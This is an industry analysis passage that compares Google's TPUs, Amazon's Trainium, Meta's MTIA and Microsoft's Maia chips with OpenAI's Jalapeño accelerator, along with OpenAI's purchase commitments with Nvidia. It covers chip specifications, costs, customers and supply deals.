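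Google still buys Nvidia's chips. In April, Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) described Nvidia GPUs as "a core part" of its range of accelerators, and the company promised to be among the first to offer Rubin systems. Google buys the chips partly for cloud customers, many of whom have software written for them and would have to adapt it to run on TPUs. In July, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the company was also using GPUs, alongside TPUs, to serve its own models.

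### From internal tool to product

Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018. Customers could use them only in Google's data centres until the second quarter of 2026, when Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own sites. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reports that these orders had brought in little revenue by July and that Alphabet expected more in 2027.

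By October, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, was calling sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to growth. He counted more than 100 significant TPU customers, according to Haranas (2026) in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Less than two weeks later, Vahdat (2026) wrote in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* of "nearly 100 customers", including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. They may have counted differently, but about 100 is a fair figure. Google has also arranged for Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI to offer TPU systems.

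Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is the largest outside user whose plans are public. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to a million TPUs. Barchart's *google has a secret weapon* puts that deal in the tens of billions of dollars, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. The April filing added about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, which Anthropic would obtain through Broadcom, but its use of that capacity is conditional.

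The 3.5 gigawatts is still 2.7 times the reported first phase of Jalapeño, and Broadcom is a supplier in both cases. Anthropic can therefore run much of its work on chips other than Nvidia's without leading its own chip design project. It gave up the chance to choose the chip's design, but it got one that Google had already improved over many generations.

Meta's deal is less certain. In February 2026, The Information reported that Meta had agreed to spend billions of dollars renting TPUs through Google Cloud over several years. Neither company would comment, according to Reuters' *Meta signs multi-billion-dollar deal to rent Google AI chips*. Meta was also discussing buying millions of TPUs for its own data centres, perhaps from 2027, but the companies had not reached an agreement (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Meta made large deals for AMD and Nvidia chips in the same month and also designs its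 own chips, so TPUs would be one part of its supply.

Google hopes direct sales will win it up to 10 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue within a few years, according to SiliconANGLE. But every TPU it sells is one it can't use for Gemini. Pichai said in July that Google's first priority was to set aside what it needed to compete at the frontier of AI, and Ghoshal reports that it still keeps most TPUs for its own work and its cloud. An AI lab that relies on TPUs therefore depends on a competitor that supplies itself first. This gives OpenAI a good reason to want its own chip, though it reportedly plans to buy some TPUs as well.

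### How far ahead Google is

Google has used TPUs for 11 years and is on its eighth generation. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, was still reaching data centres in late 2026. Unlike Jalapeño, TPUs can train models and have outside customers, about 100 of them.

Those gaps look less damaging when Jalapeño is compared with the first TPU. That chip was also for inference only, and Google bought GPUs for training until the second generation, in 2017, could do both. Google also used TPUs only internally for about three years before renting them out. OpenAI is roughly where Google was in 2015, but with a much more ambitious chip.

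But OpenAI has much stronger competition than Google had. Nvidia had not designed the K80 for neural-network inference, and the first TPU had 14 to 16 times its performance per watt, so the TPU was well worth using even with a slow memory system and unfinished software. Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell is less than twofold, and Rubin is closer still. If OpenAI's second chip is a year late or its software falls behind, Nvidia could easily overtake it.

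Designing eight generations of TPUs has also given Google practice in predicting what models will need. Vahdat points out that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, so designers have to guess what customers will want years ahead. Google has seen the results of its guesses in its own data centres, and it has had enough other work and enough profit to survive a bad one.

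## Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, designs chips mainly to cut the cost of the computing it rents out. Its customers run models and programs that Amazon didn't write, so the chips have to be usable by outsiders as well as cheap. OpenAI avoids most of the work of supporting outside users by keeping Jalapeño for its own service.

### From Annapurna Labs to Trainium

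Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip startup, in 2015. Annapurna's engineers worked on Nitro, hardware that handles networking and security so that a server's main processor is free to run customers' programs. They also designed Graviton, a general-purpose processor that AWS launched in 2018 as a cheaper alternative to Intel's. In Amazon's 2026 letter to shareholders, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that 98 percent of the 1,000 largest customers of AWS's main computing service now use Graviton, and that AI chips were following the same path.

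Graviton is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for AI chips. Customers can move many programs to Graviton by recompiling them, but AI programs written for Nvidia's GPUs often rely on kernels that Nvidia has tuned for years.

AWS announced its first AI chip, Inferentia, in 2018 and began renting it out a year later. It was for inference only, and Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, was one of its first big users. Trainium, a chip for training, reached customers in 2022. The second Inferentia, released in 2023, had the same type of core as Trainium, which left little reason to keep two families. Amazon has since concentrated on Trainium for both training and inference.

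Amazon said in its results for the end of 2025 that it had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips and that they ran most of the inference on Bedrock, its service for renting access to models. The name Trainium is now a little misleading, since inference brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

### Trainium3

Trainium3, released in December 2025, is the newest generation in general use. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) gives specifications for a 144-chip system, which work out to 144 gigabytes of HBM and 4.9 terabytes per second of bandwidth per chip. That bandwidth is less than a third of Jalapeño's.

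AWS advertises its Trainium3 system as having 4.4 times the performance of the Trainium2 system, but the older system had fewer chips (64), so each Trainium3 chip is about twice as fast as a Trainium2 chip.

The network changed more. According to SemiAnalysis, Trainium2's largest version arranged its chips in a 4 by 4 by 4 torus, where a message might cross six links. Trainium3 connects its chips through switches instead, so a message doesn't have to pass through other accelerators. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* recommends the switched design for mixture-of-experts models.

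*Peak figures for three complete systems, with speeds in quadrillions of operations per second*

| | Trainium3 | Nvidia GB300 | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 144 | 72 | 128 |
| Speed with 8-bit numbers | 362 | 360 | About 430 |
| Speed with 4-bit numbers | 362 | 1,080 | About 1,715 |
| Memory bandwidth | 706 TB/s | 576 TB/s | About 1,970 TB/s |

Based on arithmetic speeds reported by Tom's Hardware, Amazon needs twice as many Trainium3 chips to match Nvidia's GB300 system with 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia's system is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers. But Amazon's system has 23 percent more total memory bandwidth, which matters more than arithmetic speed during decode.

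Trainium3 also makes good use of that bandwidth. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) measured the chip's individual units and found that it could reach its peak memory speed with small transfers, which Nvidia's GPUs can't do. They credit dedicated hardware that prepares the transfers. They add that Annapurna designed the whole chip around tiles, the blocks into which software divides a matrix, while Nvidia added tile hardware to a processor originally built for graphics.

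### Price per unit of work

Amazon sells Trainium on the cost of a given amount of work:

cost per token = hourly cost of the system ÷ tokens it produces per hour

A chip that runs at half a GPU's speed but costs 40 percent as much per hour produces tokens at 20 percent lower cost. Amazon doesn't pay Nvidia's margin on its own chips, so it can accept slower chips as long as the extra racks, cables and electricity don't cancel out the savings.

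Jassy wrote that Trainium2 had about 30 percent better price-performance than comparable GPUs, which means the same work costs about 23 percent less. Trainium3 improves on Trainium2 by another 30 to 40 percent. He didn't name the GPUs or the workloads, and Nvidia's chips have also improved since.

Outside evidence came in November 2026, when Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results to AgentX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark for coding agents. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than every other accelerator except Nvidia's Rubin, at every response speed they compared. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Trainium3 had a lead of up to 2.28 times over the GB300. Jalapeño has no published AgentX result.

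That figure is a maximum from a preview of the results. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports a lead of only 4 percent in one comparison. Annapurna's engineers also helped SemiAnalysis validate its experiments on the chip's individual units, so the work wasn't fully independent of Amazon.

The GB300 produced its first token sooner. Faisal reports that the median request in AgentX's first dataset had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Generating that output at 100 tokens per second takes about four seconds, so a delay before the first token noticeably lengthens each step, and an agent may take hundreds of steps.

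The benchmark counts the cost of owning and running the hardware, so the cost advantage goes first to Amazon. Customers benefit only as far as Amazon lowers its prices. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026) reports that customers saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter by using Graviton and Trainium, or about 4 percent of the $46 billion in AWS sales that Amazon (2026) reported for that quarter.

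### A separate chip for decode

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced Trainium3SR, which adds a second kind of chip for decode. Trainium3 handles prefill, then passes the request to the decode chip, which keeps its data in SRAM, fast memory that sits on the processor rather than beside it like HBM (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*).

Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, its own open-weight model, which reached 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with both chips. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. At 4 bits each, the active parameters occupy 27.5 gigabytes. A full Trainium3 system has enough bandwidth to read them about 25,000 times a second, so at 400 tokens per second most of the time must go to delays rather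 than moving the data.

Amazon has therefore chosen to use different chips for prefill and decode, unlike OpenAI, which runs both on identical chips. Trainium3SR should suit customers who will pay for very fast answers, but SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit than HBM. AWS has so far offered the system only in a limited preview and may not yet know how large that market is.

Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027. 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) reports targets of ten times Trainium3's computing performance and five times its memory bandwidth, with up to 1,152 chips in one system. A year earlier, the targets were six times the performance and four times the bandwidth. Trainium3 runs no faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones, so much of the increase in performance probably comes from faster 4-bit computation. Five times the bandwidth would be about 24.5 terabytes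 per second, some 60 percent more than the first Jalapeño has.

AWS also used AI agents in the design work. The agents ran hundreds of power experiments in parallel and made an important training circuit 30 percent more energy-efficient in less than a week, a job that used to take months. Using its own models to design circuits therefore gives OpenAI less of an advantage over Amazon than it would have a year or two ago.

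### The software problem

For years, Trainium's software was hard for non-specialists to use. Most AI researchers write models in PyTorch, a programming library that normally carries out each operation as soon as the program reaches it. *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) describes how AWS relied on an add-on that instead collected many operations into a graph and then compiled it. The add-on also didn't support PyTorch's standard tools for spreading a model over many chips. Researchers had to insert special commands throughout their code and relearn how to write a training program.

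This did more harm in training than in inference. A company serving a finished model can tune a few kernels and use them for months, while researchers may try a new model design every day and need a wide range of operations to work without special effort.

The harm to Amazon is hard to separate from the effects of its other problems. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) judged in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* that Amazon had been behind in AI for a long time, although no company had a longer history of custom data-centre chips. In July 2025, an analyst asked Jassy to respond to a Wall Street view that AWS was falling behind in generative AI (Fortune, 2025). But SemiAnalysis argued that cloud companies won the largest AI customers mainly through scale, speed, partnership and price, and that advanced software mattered less. Microsoft's lead at the time came from OpenAI's business.

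AWS has since replaced the add-on with software that works the way PyTorch users expect. In principle, moving a program from an Nvidia GPU now mostly means changing the device name in the code. AWS hired the engineer who led similar work for Google's TPUs, and it uses up to 80,000 processor cores to test the software automatically.

After a couple of weeks with Trainium3, Chen and Patel liked the new system but ran into bugs. They consider it nowhere near as mature as CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, but say coding agents are helping AWS progress quickly. Codex has helped OpenAI in the same way, so a new chip's lack of software is becoming less of an obstacle for any company that can afford enough AI engineering.

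### How Anthropic filled the clusters

Anthropic became a very large customer for Amazon's chips while their software was still immature. It had engineers who could write their own kernels, and it needed far more computing than most companies. By the end of 2024, Amazon had committed to invest a total of $8 billion in Anthropic.

In October 2025, AWS opened Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, which expected to use more than a million by the end of the year. That would be most of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon reported a few weeks later. Anthropic now runs Claude for customers on both Trainium2 and Trainium3, according to Chen and Patel, and uses the chips to generate practice answers for reinforcement learning.

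Amazon (2026) announced in April that Anthropic would secure up to 5 gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips, half of what OpenAI hopes to deploy with Broadcom by the end of 2029.

With Anthropic committed, Amazon could order chips in volume without waiting for thousands of smaller customers to rewrite their programs. OpenAI doesn't need an outside customer to fill Jalapeño systems because it can fill them with its own work. But unlike OpenAI, Amazon could pay for its chips from its profits.

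Amazon takes on some risk by relying so heavily on one customer, Anthropic. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic, so a setback there would reduce the value of Amazon's stake and leave Amazon with unused chips. Anthropic can also shift work to Google's TPUs.

### Co-design between two companies

Anthropic bought Trainium capacity and also influenced the chip's design. It said in November 2024 that its engineers were working with Annapurna on future chips, writing kernels for existing ones, and contributing to AWS's software. SemiAnalysis described the 64-chip version of Trainium2 as the main one for Anthropic's and Amazon's models. The companies have published little about which features Anthropic asked for.

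OpenAI argues that a single company should plan the model and the chip together. Greg Brockman complained that only some chip vendors had listened to OpenAI's advice. Amazon had good reason to listen to Anthropic, a huge customer that it partly owned. A model developer with enough buying power, which OpenAI also has, can apparently influence a chip without employing the team that designs it.

The arrangement has drawbacks for Anthropic. Amazon makes the final decisions and has to consider other customers. It also learns about Anthropic's plans while offering competing models, including its own. And it can rent the improved chips to Anthropic's rivals, such as OpenAI, which has committed to about 2 gigawatts of Trainium from 2027. Having its own design team gives OpenAI more control and lets it keep Jalapeño from competitors, apart from any rights Microsoft has to the design.

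It is less clear that single ownership makes the chip faster. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon has published a test showing how much Claude gains from their cooperation. In the AgentX test, Trainium3 did well running GLM, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the widely used vLLM software. Jalapeño similarly did well with models that OpenAI hadn't designed for it.

Amazon's Ergo is a closer match to OpenAI's idea because Amazon designed it together with Trainium3SR, according to 凤凰网. Xie and colleagues nevertheless call its architecture "very conservative". One of its unusual choices is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and squares the rest. It needs one fewer set of weights in each expert than the usual function, so the chip reads less from memory. That should help on almost any accelerator, so it is weak evidence for designing a model around one company's chip.

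### How much Amazon still buys from Nvidia

Amazon received more than 2.1 million AI chips in the year to April 2026, and over half were Trainium. Trainium's share of the computing power was probably much smaller. A Trainium2 chip performs about 1.3 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with about 5 quadrillion for an Nvidia GB200. If Amazon had received equal numbers of each, Trainium would have supplied about a fifth of the peak computing power.

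Revenue is harder to divide by chip because Amazon's figures also include Graviton and Nitro. Amazon's chip business was bringing in more than $25 billion a year by the second quarter of 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*. The reported rise from $10 billion to $20 billion between February and April overstates the growth, because only the later figure included Nitro.

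MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) lists more than $225 billion in customer commitments for Trainium. The commitments are for future use and will take years to become revenue.

Jassy expects Trainium, once deployed at scale, to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending. He also expects AWS's operating margin on inference to be several percentage points higher than it would be with other companies' chips.

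Amazon is still buying Nvidia GPUs on a huge scale. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said in December that the company already had the world's largest fleet of them and planned to deploy 2 million more over two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). In October, Jassy said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.25 million a year. A million Nvidia GPUs a year would be 44 percent of that, or less if AWS speeds up. Like Google, AWS needs Nvidia's chips for cloud customers whose software is already written for them.

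### Selling Trainium outside the cloud

Amazon currently rents out Trainium only through AWS. Jassy called outside sales "quite possible" in his 2026 letter, and by October he had set their start for late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). The article also reports that he described the sales as a multibillion-dollar business.

In December 2025 Amazon moved Annapurna, its chip group, out of AWS into a separate organisation that reports to Jassy. Xie and colleagues think Amazon can undercut merchant chipmakers, which charge large markups.

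Outside buyers will test the software harder than Anthropic has, because many have no kernel engineers and will run the machines without AWS's staff. Amazon will also have to split its chip supply between those buyers and its own cloud, where Jassy says customers take new capacity almost as fast as AWS can install it.

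## Meta's MTIA chips

Meta resembles OpenAI more closely than Google or Amazon does, because it designs accelerators for its own products and has no large cloud business to rent out spare ones. It built the first Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users. By the time Meta was using them at scale, it also needed hardware for large language models, which those chips run badly.

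### Chips for ranking posts and advertisements

Running its best model on every post that might interest a user would take too much computing power, so Meta chooses posts in stages. A simple model narrows about a million candidates to between 10,000 and 100,000, a second model cuts those to hundreds, and a more demanding one ranks the hundreds that remain. About 90 percent of a typical model is embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers for each user, post or advertisement. The system must look up small entries scattered across as much as 300 gigabytes of these tables. The neural network that combines the entries is much smaller than a large language model.

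Meta started work on the first MTIA chip in 2020 and planned a full rollout for 2022. By then the chip looked less viable, and Meta decided not to use it widely, according to Joshi's *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*. Meta compared the chip with an unnamed GPU. SemiAnalysis made inquiries and concluded that the GPU came from Nvidia's Ampere generation, which Nvidia had already replaced. Meta was also the largest single buyer of Nvidia's newer H100 that year.

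The second chip, MTIA 2i, did reach large-scale use. Coburn, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* that the designers left out HBM to save money and power. The chip has 256 megabytes of fast SRAM, backed by cheaper, low-power memory with a thirteenth of the SRAM's bandwidth. This works because recommendation models keep reusing the same data. SRAM supplies 40 to 60 percent of the embedding entries the chip needs and more than 95 percent of the data for the neural network.

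### What the second chip saved

Coburn and colleagues report that MTIA 2i cut total cost of ownership by an average of 44 percent compared with GPUs for the models Meta had put into production. In their results for nine individual models, MTIA 2i did between 1.33 and 2.1 times as much work per dollar of total cost as the GPU, averaging 1.67 times. At that average, the same work costs about 40 percent less, which is close to the 44 percent figure.

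The saving came almost entirely from cheaper hardware. Per watt, the chip did between 0.8 and 1.21 times as much work as the GPU, and the average was almost exactly 1. A company short of electricity, as OpenAI is, would have gained very little from the chip.

Meta again did not name the GPU, so the 44 percent may not apply to the best GPU on sale at the time. But it tested the chips on live traffic, dividing users between the two kinds of hardware. The figures also include a 10 to 15 percent loss of throughput, which the designers had hoped to avoid, from making the chip correct memory errors itself. The cheaper memory has no built-in error correction, and 24 percent of the 1,700 servers Meta checked had memory errors.

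Owning the chip also let Meta fix problems faster. In 2024 it updated the chip's low-level software across its whole fleet 23 times, compared with one or two times a year for the GPUs it had bought. One update fixed a fault that could cut busy servers off from their accelerators.

### When the models change first

Chip designers work from a forecast of what models will need, and the hardware often reaches production two years later, according to Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026). Models can change a great deal in much less time. One of Meta's top five recommendation models took eight months to go from its first test on MTIA 2i to a full launch, and in that time Meta's engineers increased the computation for each candidate from 140 million to 940 million operations. The chip's performance per dollar rose from half the GPU's to 1.8 times the GPU's.

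Part of that gain came from designing the model to fit the chip. One proposed improvement would have tripled some of the model's inputs. Its working data would no longer have fit in SRAM, and throughput would have fallen by 90 percent. The engineers instead added two layers to the model, which improved its predictions by a similar amount and kept the data in SRAM.

Some of Meta's forecasts were wrong. MTIA 2i has circuits that skip zeros in a model's weights and others that do 8-bit arithmetic at twice the normal speed, but Meta makes little use of either. Skipping zeros can make a model's predictions less accurate, and converting a model to 8-bit numbers usually takes a lot of work for a small gain. New models also needed operations that the chip's specialised circuits handled poorly. Engineers got these working with the help of the chip's small programmable cores.

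Programmable cores couldn't make up for slow memory, though. Meta designed MTIA 2i before ChatGPT set off the boom in language models. Llama 2 7B, a small Meta language model, has about 14 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits each. MTIA 2i can read 204.8 gigabytes per second from its main memory, so reading the weights takes about 68 milliseconds per token, longer than Meta's limit of 60. In Meta's tests, the chip processed prompts quickly enough but exceeded the limit when generating the answer. Jalapeño has 75 times as much memory bandwidth as MTIA 2i.

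### Four more chips

Meta has since switched to HBM and planned four more generations, which it develops with Broadcom. TSMC makes them.

*Meta's newer chips, as of late 2026*

| Chip | Main purpose | Memory bandwidth | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training recommendation models | First of the four | In use |
| MTIA 400 | Recommendation and generative AI | 51% more than the 300 | Production probably began in September 2026 |
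| MTIA 450 (Arke) | Generative AI inference | Twice the 400 | First samples in September 2026, data centres in the first half of 2027 |
| MTIA 500 (Astrid) | Generative AI inference | 50% more than the 450 | Data centres by the end of 2027 |

MTIA 300 speeds up data exchange between accelerators, a bottleneck in training recommendation models. GPUs use the same circuits for this exchange as for the training arithmetic, so each slows the other. MTIA 300 has separate circuits for communication (Meta, 2026). With a 150-billion-parameter model on 40 accelerators, communication took about a quarter as long as on an equivalent GPU cluster. Meta did not say how much sooner the whole training run finished.

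The status of the MTIA 400 is less clear. According to an internal memo seen by Reuters and cited in The News International's *Meta to double AI compute to 14 gigawatts by 2027* (2026), Meta planned to start producing a chip code-named Iris in September after six weeks of testing without major problems. The article calls Iris the programme's fourth generation, which would make it the MTIA 400.

Meta received its first 12 MTIA 450 samples on 1 September, according to 杨 in *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*. The chips performed within 2 to 3 percent of Meta's simulations. Engineers ran one of the company's own models on them on the first day, but still expected to spend months debugging and tuning.

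Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice president of engineering, reportedly said the company had committed to deploying more than 1 gigawatt of its own chips over the next 12 months. That is similar to the reported 1.3-gigawatt first phase of Jalapeño. But Meta is aiming for 14 gigawatts of computing from all suppliers by 2027, so a gigawatt of MTIA chips would be about 7 percent of the total.

Meta has dropped its most ambitious design, Olympus, which it had planned to use for both training and inference from 2028 or 2029. In February, *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks* (Çıtak, 2026) cited a report by The Information that blamed technical problems. In September, Song gave cost as the reason, saying that paying about 30 percent more for a chip that did both jobs would be completely unacceptable at a scale of several gigawatts.

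Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026) support the earlier account in *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, saying that the hardware design was too aggressive and the software was far from ready. These technical problems probably mattered more than the extra cost of a dual-purpose chip, much of which Meta could have foreseen when it began the project.

The cancellation also undermined Meta's acquisition of Rivos, a startup on which it had spent more than $2.5 billion. Meta had planned to use Rivos's GPU technology in Olympus. The acquisition also let Meta manage chip manufacturing and testing without a partner such as Broadcom. Ma and colleagues say that Meta will now keep its existing architecture through the MTIA 600, and that Phoebe, a new design using Rivos technology, will not tape out until 2028.

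### Whether the programmes got "off the ground"

In August, Shan and colleagues praised Jalapeño and contrasted it with Meta's and Microsoft's chip programmes, which they described as "not getting off the ground despite being at it for much longer".

Meta (2026) said in March that it was using hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips for inference on posts and advertisements. The number makes the programme sound larger than it is, because MTIA 2i is a small chip. Half a million of them, at their maximum rating of 85 watts, would draw 42.5 megawatts, as much as about 61,000 Jalapeño accelerators. Meta gets similar performance from a server with 24 of the chips as from one with eight GPUs, so half a million would replace roughly 167,000 GPUs.

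Shan and colleagues' judgement was fair for large language models when they made it. Meta had tested its chips with Llama, but those it designed for generative AI were still unproven at scale. That could change in 2027. *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (Liu, 2026) cites industry sources who think Meta's chip orders could soon catch up with Google's or Amazon's. Ma and colleagues are more sceptical, because Meta has cancelled so many designs that some suppliers now give priority to Google and Amazon.

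Microsoft's Maia chips have a similar record. Microsoft introduced its first AI chip, Maia 100, in 2023 (Tech Brew, 2026). It was for the company's own cloud, which continued to rely mainly on Nvidia. The Information reported in June 2025 that the next version was at least six months late, partly because of unplanned design changes. Microsoft launched it as Maia 200 in January 2026, with 7 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, less than half of Jalapeño's.

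Microsoft said Maia 200 delivered 30 percent more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it was then using, and that the chip would run OpenAI's models. It had already installed some in a data centre in Iowa, months before OpenAI had working silicon to show, but did not say how many.

Microsoft had run OpenAI's models for years and knew what they needed, but its second chip was late anyway, so knowing the workload is evidently not enough to produce a competitive chip on time.

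### Why Meta keeps buying other companies' chips

Meta has no chip of its own designed mainly for training large language models, and cancelling Olympus delayed its getting one. It still depends heavily on Nvidia. In February it agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, according to Techzine, and it has also reportedly agreed to rent Google's TPUs.

Meta buys GPUs even for recommendation, the work it knows best. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), a paper on Meta's use of AMD chips, compares AMD's MI350X with Nvidia's B200 on ten recommendation models. With equal numbers of chips, the MI350X trained the models 1.2 percent faster on average. The B200 did more work per watt, but electricity is a small part of Meta's total cost, so Meta favours the cheaper MI350X.

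Customising bought hardware can go wrong in the same way as designing a chip. Meta ordered Nvidia GB200-generation systems with one GPU per host processor instead of the standard two. The extra processors and memory suited recommendation work, but Meta's language-model teams had to use the same machines. Ma and colleagues calculate that these systems cost 14 percent more to own and run than the standard ones, and say the decision cost Meta billions of dollars.

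Ma and colleagues expect Meta to repeat the mistake with AMD's MI450. Meta's recommendation engineers chose a version with half the computing silicon before the company set up TBD Lab, its new team for advanced models, and TBD Lab doesn't want that version. Ma and colleagues doubt that outside customers would want it either. Dina (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has confirmed that the company is exploring selling computing capacity, which makes outside demand more important.

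Ma and colleagues blame much of this on Meta's management, including performance reviews every six months that reward quick results over long-term plans. A better-run company might waste less, but Meta's managers could hardly have known when they approved MTIA 2i that language models would soon need so much memory bandwidth. A company that designs chips only for itself needs another supplier when its forecast is wrong. Coburn and colleagues say Meta always planned to use GPUs for models that didn't suit MTIA 2i.

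### How far Jalapeño avoids the problem

Meta is trying to reduce the risk by releasing a new chip about every six months. It builds each one from chiplets, separate pieces of silicon in one package, and reuses the same racks and network. If a design takes two years, Meta can get a new feature into its data centres within two and a half years by starting a design every six months, or within three years by starting one a year. To respond much faster, it has to shorten the design work, which it hopes to do by upgrading one chiplet at a time.

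OpenAI has relied more on making Jalapeño general, with one pool of chips for every phase of a request. If a future model uses a new form of attention or a different arrangement of experts, Codex can probably write the kernels, as it did for the models in the August tests. This protects OpenAI against most changes in language model design, as long as the models still generate text one token at a time.

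It offers less protection if the models come to need a different balance of hardware, the problem that made MTIA 2i unsuitable for language models. Experimental language models called diffusion models produce many tokens at once, so they do more arithmetic for each byte they read. If OpenAI switched to them, Jalapeño's high memory bandwidth would help less. A model that needed 8-bit numbers would also run much more slowly on Jalapeño.

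Meta could keep using MTIA 2i for recommendation after its newest models had become too demanding for the chip. OpenAI could run its older and smaller models on ageing Jalapeño chips, but it has no separate business with a workload as large as Meta's recommendation systems.

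## What Jalapeño changes in OpenAI's reliance on Nvidia

OpenAI's planned purchases from Nvidia have grown since it announced that it would design its own chip. Jalapeño could still change the relationship, because OpenAI can ask for better terms if it has an alternative, and because it wants more computing power than Nvidia alone is likely to supply. The effect will depend on how many Jalapeño chips OpenAI can get and what they cost compared with Nvidia's newest systems.

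### How far the dependence goes

Until early 2026, OpenAI relied on Nvidia's chips "almost exclusively" for both training and inference, Axios reported in June. OpenAI had only recently begun running some inference on chips from Cerebras, whose processors each take up most of a silicon wafer.

Brockman told Stratechery in September that Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. The GPUs were almost certainly Nvidia's. He didn't name the manufacturer, but he went on to describe the training computers OpenAI builds with Nvidia's hardware. "We need Nvidia, there's no question about it," he said. He added that OpenAI runs a lot of its inference on Nvidia's chips and was "leaning in even more".

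The interviewer had just asked Brockman whether it was a problem to publicise Jalapeño before OpenAI could ship it in volume. He had reason to be polite, because Nvidia decides how much of its output each customer gets and OpenAI can't risk annoying it. But OpenAI's spending plans support what he said.

### From $100 billion to $30 billion

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent, which is usually a nonbinding statement of plans. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems came into service. Two months later, Nvidia warned its shareholders that the companies might never reach a final agreement.

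Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI became a $30 billion equity stake. Nvidia invested in a February 2026 funding round alongside Amazon and SoftBank. OpenAI said at the time that it would use 3 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity for inference and 2 gigawatts of Rubin systems for training, so most of the capacity it named was for inference, the kind of work Jalapeño does.

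OpenAI did not cut its purchases to match Nvidia's smaller investment. In August, Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts through 2030, possibly rising to 16, and valued the business at roughly $600 billion. Nvidia did not say how much of this was under contract. Under the letter of intent, Nvidia would have invested up to $10 billion per gigawatt. Its $30 billion investment works out to $2.5 billion per gigawatt over 12 gigawatts, so OpenAI has to find far more of the money elsewhere.

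About a third of the 12 gigawatts will go to the campus in southern Ohio. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that the site would host only Nvidia's computing equipment, so OpenAI will not be able to use its own chip at its largest planned site. Nvidia is providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts and has an option on another 3.75. OpenAI (2026) has agreed to take about 8 gigawatts in all, counting only the power that reaches the computers. The first 800 megawatts should be ready by 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026).

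Accounts of the deal differ. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives the lease as 10 years, while Nvidia, a party to the deal, says 20. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, says Nvidia is backing the value of the data centres and not OpenAI's rent, but Nvidia says it is supporting defined portions of the lease and power payments as well as the site's residual value. The guarantee takes effect in phases between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays.

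Axios expected the deal to revive fears of a "circular" bubble, in which suppliers fund the customers who buy their products. Nvidia says the financing isn't circular because OpenAI will pay the lease. That only partly answers the concern, because OpenAI is losing money and will pay partly with money from investors, including Nvidia. But $30 billion is only 5 percent of $600 billion, so Nvidia is far from paying for its own sales.

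### What OpenAI has agreed to buy elsewhere

*OpenAI Jalapeño Chip Beats Nvidia on Inference Efficiency* (Hart, 2026) describes OpenAI as already running a supply chain with several vendors. Most of the capacity from that supply chain is still to come.

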